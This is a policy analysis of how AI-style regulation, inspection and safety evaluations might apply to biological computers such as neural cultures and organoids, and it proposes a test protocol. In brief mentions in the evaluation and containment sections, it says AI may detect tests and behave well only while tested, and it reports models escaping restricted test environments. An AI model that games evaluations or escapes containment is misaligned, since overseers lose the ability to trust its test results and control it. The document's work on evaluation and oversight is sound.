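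The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for dealing with technology that negotiators can't foresee. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on the treaty's lists. The lists mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. An AI treaty could similarly limit dangerous systems on any hardware, while using a list of chips for routine inspections. A technical committee could add other hardware to the list once it became capable enough. Inspectors would still have to find a biological facility, with fewer clues than they have for a large data centre.

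### Which stem-cell rules bind companies

Biological computers are subject to rules that silicon computers are not, because their cells come from people. These rules protect donors, animals and possibly the tissue itself, but they could also slow or expose a dangerous project if they applied to the company running it.

| Rule | Does it bind a private company? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK Human Tissue Act | Yes, if it stores or uses donated cells for research | Does not cover cell lines or organoids grown from them |
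| German Stem Cell Act | Yes, if it uses embryonic stem cells | Does not cover reprogrammed adult cells |
| US National Institutes of Health rules | Only if it takes the agency's money | Mainly concern where embryonic cells come from |
| International stem-cell guidelines | Indirectly, through funders and journals | Require only reporting for organoids in a dish |
| China's organoid guidelines | They are guidance rather than a statute | Set no numerical limits |

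The Nuffield Council concludes that no British law or regulator covers the creation and use of brain organoids. Parliament passed the Human Tissue Act in 2004 after scandals over hospitals that kept organs without proper consent. The Act covers cells from a person's body but excludes material created outside the body, so it stops applying once a laboratory has turned donated cells into a cell line. A separate law on embryos also stops applying once researchers have taken an embryo apart to make stem cells.

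According to the Nuffield Council, publicly funded work in the United States goes through several review committees, while private money and permissive state laws allow a wider range of research. Organoids from reprogrammed adult cells are largely unregulated at the federal level. The US government, the field's largest known funder, could still require safety reports from its grant recipients, but that requirement would not apply to a company that relied on venture capital.

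The main international standard comes from the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a scientific association. Its 2021 guidelines sort research into categories. Scientists need only report work in the least restricted category, and should not do work in the most restricted one at all. Organoids in a dish fall in the least restricted category, however complex they are. The association has made three substantial revisions to its guidelines in 18 years, according to the Asilomar Conference report. A targeted update in 2025 dealt with models of embryos, not brains. The guidelines have force because some funders require compliance and journals check for it. They therefore have some influence over companies that publish, such as Cortical Labs, but none over a company that works in secret with its own money.

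In April 2025, China issued what the Nuffield Council believes are the first ethics guidelines specifically for organoids. They call for specialised ethics committees and for several methods of checking brain organoids for signs of consciousness. *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids model* (2026) says they cap the proportion of human cells in animals, while the Nuffield Council, relying on an English commentary, reports no numerical thresholds. Both could be right if the guidelines require a cap but don't specify a number. Any such cap would apply to transplants into animals, not to computers.

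Rules for organoids may also miss the CL1, the most widely sold biological computer, because it contains a flat culture rather than a three-dimensional organoid. The Nuffield Council uses the phrase "neural organoids and similar models", but its examples of similar models are also three-dimensional. Any rule for biological computers would need to define them by what they use neurons for, rather than by the shape of the tissue.

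#### What donors agreed to

Most donors give broad consent, which lets researchers use their cells for many unspecified purposes. Stem-cell lines can last indefinitely, so a line from years ago could end up in a commercial computer its donor never imagined. Participants at the Asilomar meeting thought this could trouble some people, such as those with religious objections to human–machine hybrids. They did not agree on how specific consent should be.

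Withdrawing consent may also be impossible in practice once a laboratory has made a cell line. China's guidelines address the problem with dynamic consent, in which researchers ask donors again when the research takes an unexpected direction. The Nuffield Council recommends that consent forms mention organoids wherever their use is realistic, and it says donors may care about commercial use, among other things. It does not recommend repeated consent, because the evidence on whether donors want it is mixed and contacting them again is costly.

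Britain's Human Tissue Act requires consent for storing and using donated cells for certain purposes, including research into how the human body works. A company that collected cells only to sell computing time might argue that it was not doing such research.

Better consent would protect donors but do little to limit biological computing. A company needs only one willing donor, who could be an employee, and can then grow cells from that person's line indefinitely. The Nuffield Council also wants British tissue banks to refuse overseas requests for uses that would be illegal or unethical in Britain. That would work like a small export control based on the purpose of the research, but a refused applicant could try a bank in another country.

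### Could the tissue have feelings?

Much of the pressure for new rules comes from a concern that neural tissue might one day be able to feel. Present organoids probably cannot. Participants at the Asilomar meeting pointed out that organoids lack the links between the thalamus and the cortex that scientists think mammals need for consciousness. Unless researchers transplant them, organoids also have no senses, no way to act and no body to regulate. Thomas Hartung told Spichak that experiments are still "so far away" from producing anything relevant to ethicists, although an ethicist attends his laboratory's meetings.

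The case for precaution starts from how little anyone knows about consciousness. Some organoids contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee, and scientists increasingly regard bees as possibly sentient. Supporters of precaution argue that uncertainty should not delay proportionate protection. Britain took this approach when it gave crabs and octopuses legal protection after researchers assessed them against eight criteria for sentience.

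A bee's brain has far more structure than a neuron culture of the same size, so the number of neurons alone is a weak reason for concern. But the argument that organoids are unlikely to be sentient because they can't sense or act is weaker for biological computers than for other organoids, because a closed loop gives the tissue a crude form of both. The Nuffield Council suggests that connecting tissue to a computer in this way may make sentience more likely.

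If present tissue is far too simple to be sentient, ordinary laboratory oversight is enough. The precautionary view favours setting markers in advance, such as a certain size or pattern of activity, that would trigger closer review. The Nuffield Council takes a middle position, calling new legislation premature but wanting experts to agree on markers of possible sentience that would prompt deeper ethical review without automatically stopping the work.

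Such markers would overlap with some signs of capability, including complex structure and responsive behaviour, but they could mislead anyone concerned with AI safety; for example, an organoid might show signs of pain and be useless as a computer. A developer could also stay below a size limit by connecting thousands of small cultures, though nobody has shown that this would make a capable system.

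### The proposed standing body

In November 2025 a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers called for a "continuing international process" to monitor and guide organoid research. The Asilomar meeting took up the idea the same month. One working group there said that nobody knows how much of this research is under way, because no central record exists.

Participants wanted an international body to follow publications, conferences and funding, hold regular discussions and write guidance for local review committees. They generally preferred guidance to binding rules and worried that a bureaucratic system would lose scientists' support. They did not decide who would run the body, who would pay for it, or whether it should be a new organisation.

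A body like this could identify important scientific advances early. But its methods suit university research and would reveal much less about a company that published nothing. Its interests also differ from an AI regulator's. The Asilomar report's discussion of misuse covers bioweapons, and its questions about biocomputing are about consent and the moral status of the tissue. An AI specialist on the staff could add questions about capability with little extra work, since much of the evidence would be in the same publications.

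### Finding a large facility and judging what it can do

Suppose a company secretly built a site with 100,000 machines like the CL1, which together would hold nearly as many neurons as a human brain. The site would draw about 2.3 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. If staff changed the culture medium by hand three times a week and each change took one minute, the work would take 125 full-time staff, though pumps could replace most of them. If each culture lived six months, the site would need 200,000 new cultures a year.

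| Who might notice | What they would see | Would they learn what the system can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of machines and growth media | Exceptionally large, repeated orders | No |
| Waste contractors | Large amounts of used medium and dead tissue | No |
| An export licensing office | The goods and the buyer, if the goods need a licence | Only if it asks for tests |
| An ethics committee | The source of the cells and possible signs of sentience | Only incidentally |
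| The electricity company | Ordinary demand for a data centre | No |

Suppliers are the most likely to notice large orders of neurons or growth media, but they have no general duty to report them. Governments could create one. The EU already requires businesses that sell certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives to report suspicious purchases. A similar rule for biological computing could exempt established hospitals and drug companies, and it would not require anyone to estimate FLOPs.

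Monitoring supplies would work only while capable systems had to be large. A brain-sized system that used cells as efficiently as the brain does would need far fewer supplies and could fit in an ordinary laboratory. Finding it would probably depend on an employee or scientific collaborator reporting it.

The Nuffield Council recommends that British institutions, including companies, keep a record of every organoid project. Each institution's own research managers would receive the entries, so a secretive company would be reporting only to itself. A national register would be more useful, but the Council found no obvious organisation to run one and no way to make reporting compulsory without new laws.

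None of these arrangements includes a test of what the neurons can do. The EU's systemic-risk rules do require such tests, but officials could not enforce them on a system they had not found.

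## Whether model evaluations would work on living systems

If inspectors found a site full of trained cultures, or a company offered one for testing, the inspectors would want to know what the cultures could do and how often they did anything dangerous. Testers of conventional AI give a model many tasks, start each task from the same saved weights, and count how often the model succeeds or misbehaves. That method relies on five assumptions, which hold to different degrees for living and brain-inspired systems.

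| Assumption | Neural culture | Neuromorphic chip that keeps learning | Digital model with a living part |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will use the same system that testers saw | Only for a short time | Until it learns something new | True of the software only |
| Testers can reset and copy it | No | Usually, if the chip is digital | The software only |
| Many trials can run at once | Only on different cultures | Yes, on copies | Only with different cultures |
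| Testers can read its internal state | Only a small sample | Usually, if the chip is digital | The software only |
| Testing leaves it unchanged | No | If testers can switch learning off | The software only, if frozen |

A culture does worst because it changes even when nobody is using it. Zhou and colleagues write its state at each step as

θₜ = g(iₜ₋₁, θₜ₋₁),

where θ is the state, g is the way the culture adapts, and i is whatever last affected it. That can be its own spikes, the feedback, or nothing at all.

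Testing also changes the cultures. In the food-seeking study, cultures given the worst stimulation settings made correct moves less often from one episode to the next, and this trend differed significantly from that of fluid without neurons. The sessions had therefore altered those cultures without teaching them the task.

A digital chip such as Loihi 2 is much easier to test, because it stores its weights as numbers that testers could save before a test and restore afterwards. The difficulty is that a manufacturer can test a chip at the factory, but a year after the sale each customer's chip has learned different things.

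If a digital model includes living cells, testers should first retrain the software without them to see whether the cells improve its performance. If the retrained software does just as well, as it nearly did in the Braille study, the developer could remove the cells and use an ordinary evaluation.

Software doesn't fully meet the assumptions either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. This is less of a problem with today's cultures. The food-seeking cultures received a single number before each move, which leaves almost no room for clues that a test is under way, and a tester could replay the exact pulses recorded in normal use. A culture capable enough to be dangerous would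 need much richer inputs, so this advantage would shrink.

### Behaviour tests and audits

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* distinguishes three ways to audit an AI system. A black-box audit supplies inputs and observes outputs, a white-box audit inspects the weights and internal activity, and an "outside-the-box" audit examines records of the training data and development process. The paper argues that neuromorphic systems are hard to audit in any of these ways, because their weights keep changing and tiny differences can alter how the whole network behaves.

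Black-box audits could still be useful for living systems because they need only inputs and outputs. A driving examiner tests people without copying, resetting or reading their brains. Because a living culture changes constantly, the results of a behaviour test are noisier and stay valid for a limited time, but they still provide evidence. The comparison with drivers is weakened by the fact that examiners can rely on long experience of how people drive after passing, and nobody has that experience with trained cultures.

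Most existing tests for dangerous abilities use language or computer code. A cell culture whose only outputs are "turn left", "turn right" and "go forward" can't take a test on making weapons, and it couldn't help anyone make them. A living system capable of causing that kind of harm would need some way to take in complex information and act on it, and testers could use the same inputs and outputs.

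White-box audits don't carry over to a neuron culture, because no laboratory can measure all its synapses. Training records carry over somewhat better. An operator can log every pulse a culture receives from the day it goes onto the chip, which would be a more complete record than most developers have of a language model's training text. But nobody could reproduce the culture from the log, because another dish of cells would respond differently to the same pulses.

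*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* argues more convincingly that chips that learn from their surroundings would be hard to audit. A device that adapts to the sounds and images in someone's home may keep no record of them, so an auditor could not check what it learned from or whether the people it observed had agreed to it.

#### Recordings in place of weights

Recordings of neural activity are the obvious substitute for weights, and they take up little storage. Sixty electrodes that each detect ten spikes a second produce about 52 million entries a day, which an ordinary laptop can store. But the electrodes pick up only a small share of the activity, and the recordings show only which cells were active, not how strongly they connect. A harmful response that appears only in rare circumstances might leave no trace in the recordings until those circumstances arise.

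*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* proposes studying a network's overall dynamics instead, such as how closely its neurons synchronise, which patterns of activity it tends to settle into, and how easily a disturbance pushes it out of them. These measures could detect that a system has changed, but nobody has shown that they can identify what it has learned to do.

The most practical use of recordings is to detect when a culture has changed since its last safety test. An operator could send the same short set of pulses every day and compare the responses with those recorded during that test. A large difference would mean that the test results may no longer apply. This check would miss any change that affected behaviour but not those responses, and the pulses themselves would alter the culture slightly.

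Having no weights to read would hinder evaluations of living systems less than being unable to copy those systems. Developers can read every weight in a large language model and still cannot fully explain its behaviour, so they too depend heavily on behaviour tests.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a system does something dangerous in 1 percent of trials. The chance that n independent trials all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs

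n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 trials after rounding up. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500.

The table compares one culture with 299 copies of a program. It assumes that the culture and each copy take one step per second, so the whole difference comes from copying.

| Length of each trial | One culture | 299 copies of a program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 minutes | 1 second |
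| 30 steps | 2.5 hours | 30 seconds |
| 1 hour (3,600 steps) | 12.5 days | 1 hour |
| 8 hours (28,800 steps) | 100 days | 8 hours |

The wait matters little for short trials, but long tasks are a problem because 100 days is more than half the time a CL1 can keep its cells alive.

Real cultures are also slower than one step per second. Each move in the food-seeking study took 6 to 12 seconds. At that pace, 299 games of 30 moves would take 15 to 30 hours, plus about 10 hours for two-minute rests between games. Schottlender and colleagues worked at a similar pace with the digit-reading culture, taking about three hours to show it 1,000 images and then letting it rest for another three.

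Rare behaviour takes much longer to find. If the dangerous act happened once in 10,000 trials, the tester would need to run 29,956 trials. At 30 moves per trial, that would take one culture two to four months without rest.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays at 1 percent. If a culture develops a dangerous habit through feedback, 299 harmless trials on its first day give little information about how it will behave on its thirtieth. Rests between trials help only if they are long enough for the effects of earlier stimulation to fade, and researchers don't yet know how long that is.

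Testing several cultures at once saves time, but it shows how cultures trained in a certain way tend to behave and doesn't establish that any particular one is safe. If one culture in ten were dangerous, a tester would need 29 cultures for a 95 percent chance of including at least one dangerous culture. Schottlender and colleagues likewise do not treat their results, which came from a single culture, as estimates for cultures in general.

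### Harder to test, but slower to do harm

Testing a culture is slower because it cannot be copied, and some tests would also change it permanently. With software, testers can train a copy to misbehave, find out how much damage it could do, and delete it. Doing the same with a culture would alter the only specimen.

Testers might also fail to bring out what a culture can do. The food-seeking cultures' performance depended heavily on the stimulation settings. A tester who chose poor settings would conclude that the cells had learned nothing. Software testers have a similar problem with the wording of their instructions, but they can try thousands of wordings on identical copies of a model.

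The condition of the electrodes also affects performance. With the same number of feedback electrodes, Schottlender and colleagues reached a best accuracy of 87.6 percent using stable electrodes and 83.3 percent using electrodes whose signals drifted. In later experiments, activity became concentrated in one small part of the array, and accuracy fell even after they adjusted the setup. A developer who has worked with one culture for months might get far better performance from it than an inspector who has a week.

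A defender of living systems can reply that the features that make these systems hard to test also limit the harm they can do. For slowness, the math gives this some support. If each trial takes t seconds and the dangerous act has a small probability p per trial, a tester needs about 3t/p seconds for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. In normal use, the act will happen once every t/p seconds on average. A slower system lengthens both times by the same factor, so the test always takes about three times as long as the average wait for the first dangerous act.

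The number of copies matters more. After n trials with no dangerous act, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. If people then use the system m times under the same conditions, the expected number of dangerous acts is at most about

3m / n.

Suppose testers spend 18 days on a culture that then works for 162 days. The later use is nine times as long as the test, so the limit is 27 acts. A program that passes a million trials and then runs a billion times has a limit of 3,000. Copying software allows more trials, but it increases later use even more, so a test can cover a much larger share of a culture's working life than of a program's.

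Living cultures are also easier to contain than conventional AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) described incidents in which frontier companies' models escaped from restricted test environments. A culture cannot copy itself to another computer, and it can act only through its attached electronics, which an operator can disconnect.

This reply is convincing for anything like today's devices. It would be weaker for a system as capable as a person, because a single act could be catastrophic, and slow thinking does not stop people from planning crimes. It also fails for a hybrid in which living cells make occasional decisions and fast software carries out each one thousands of times.

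### NeuroBench

*NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) is a standard set of tests for brain-inspired computing. It measures an algorithm's accuracy, memory use, share of connections set to zero, share of neurons inactive at any moment, and number of synaptic operations. For complete machines, it measures accuracy, speed and energy use.

NeuroBench's tasks for algorithms include learning new spoken words from a few examples and predicting a monkey's finger movements from recordings of its brain. On the recordings from one monkey, a spiking network predicted the movements as well as an ordinary network did, but with 276 operations per prediction instead of 3,836. NeuroBench measures how well a system does a useful task and what resources it uses, but it has no test of whether the system might do something harmful.

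The first version of the algorithm tests also assumed digital calculation in regular time steps, which excludes living cells and many analogue chips. Yik and colleagues left closed-loop tasks, in which a system's output affects its next input, for later versions. *A benchmarking framework for embodied neuromorphic agents* (D'Angelo, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a way to test brain-inspired systems that control robots, which would be closer to how researchers use cell cultures.

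In NeuroBench's spoken-word task, a model first learns 100 words in five languages, then goes through ten more rounds, each adding ten words from a new language with five examples of each. After every round, the benchmark tests it on all the words so far. A safety evaluator could use the same schedule to check whether a system still avoids dangerous actions after it has learned something new.

The tests of complete machines also include the time and energy spent preparing inputs and interpreting outputs. Evaluations of living systems should cover those stages too, because the encoder and decoder that perform them may account for most of a hybrid system's capabilities.

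### A workable test protocol

Testers could combine these methods with controls from the best experiments on cultures. A reasonable procedure would have seven steps:

1. Define the dangerous behaviour and the maximum acceptable rate before testing begins.
2. Search for effective stimulation settings on one group of cultures, then fix the settings, encoder and decoder and test a second group. Also test the developer's own best settings.
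3. Record each culture's response to a standard set of pulses.
4. Run the trials in several sessions on different days, with the tasks in random order. Include sessions without feedback, to see what the culture does when the test is not teaching it.
5. Repeat the trials with fluid in place of cells, with scrambled outputs, and with software retrained to work without the culture.
6. Send the standard pulses again and check whether the rate of dangerous behaviour has changed between sessions.
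7. Give the result an expiry date, and monitor the system while people use it.

Random order matters because a culture changes over time. If all the difficult tasks came last, testers could not tell the effect of difficulty from the effect of age. Zhou and colleagues similarly avoided testing their stimulation settings in steadily rising or falling order.

They also calculated how fast performance rose or fell across episodes, then shuffled the data 2,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference between groups. A safety tester could use the same method to check whether the rate of dangerous acts changes between sessions.

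The controls without cells help testers find the source of a danger. If the retrained software misbehaves just as often as the hybrid, removing the culture would not make the system safer. But a hybrid's failure on the test still counts, whichever part is responsible.

The procedure is practical for short tasks. Twenty-nine CL1s, each running 299 games of 30 moves, would finish in about 25 to 40 hours, including rests, though the controls and repeat sessions might extend the work to a few weeks. Cortical Labs' Melbourne centre has 120 units, and an outside evaluator could run the test over the company's cloud service without a laboratory. If one culture in ten misbehaved in 1 percent of its games, the test would have about a 94 percent chance of catching at least one such act.

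Monitoring would need to cover both behaviour and neural activity. Software could block forbidden outputs and disconnect the culture if its response to standard pulses changed too much. Operators could also mix test tasks into ordinary work to detect gradual changes before the next full evaluation.

There is a precedent for assessing a system that is still learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A culture never finishes training, so its operator could produce such documentation at regular intervals and whenever the culture gained a new skill.

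The protocol would be least reliable for a highly capable system that performs long tasks. Training twenty-nine cultures for years each would be extremely expensive, and the owner might have only one. A tester could then draw some conclusions about that culture's recent behaviour, but very few about rare acts or what it might learn next.

### Who would have to run the tests

Several AI companies have promised to test their models and to add safeguards when the models reach certain capabilities. Like capability triggers in law, these promises can cover unusual hardware. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for "AI systems" that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. That wording would cover a living system with the same ability.

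OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets measurable thresholds and commits the company not to deploy a model above them until it has adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a finding that triggered stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

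Some safeguards would need to change for living systems. Anthropic gives much attention to the theft of model weights in its recommendations to the industry, but someone stealing a trained culture would have to take the cells and keep them alive. The company publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so a culture could go into use and die between two reports.

The larger problem is that these frameworks bind only the companies that adopt them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts 16 companies that agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four that joined later. Twelve had published one. METR names no biological computing company among them. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM, which makes the NorthPole chip, has summarised its existing governance practices but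 has not published a framework for severe risks.

Even the published policies are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve companies and found that a company that adopted every leading practice among them would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies can also revise their policies. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

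Some of these promises now have legal backing. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. But California and New York require frameworks only from developers above their compute thresholds, so a company with a capable cell culture and no large digital model would not need one in either state.

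A company like Cortical Labs could still make a voluntary commitment by adapting the example framework METR has drafted for "Pre-Frontier AI" developers. It might commit to an independent evaluation as soon as one of its cultures met DARPA's final targets, which are a human-level score at Ms. Pac-Man and a skill that lasts three days without training. A culture that met both targets would still be far from dangerous, so evaluators would have time to practise on living systems before much depended on the results.
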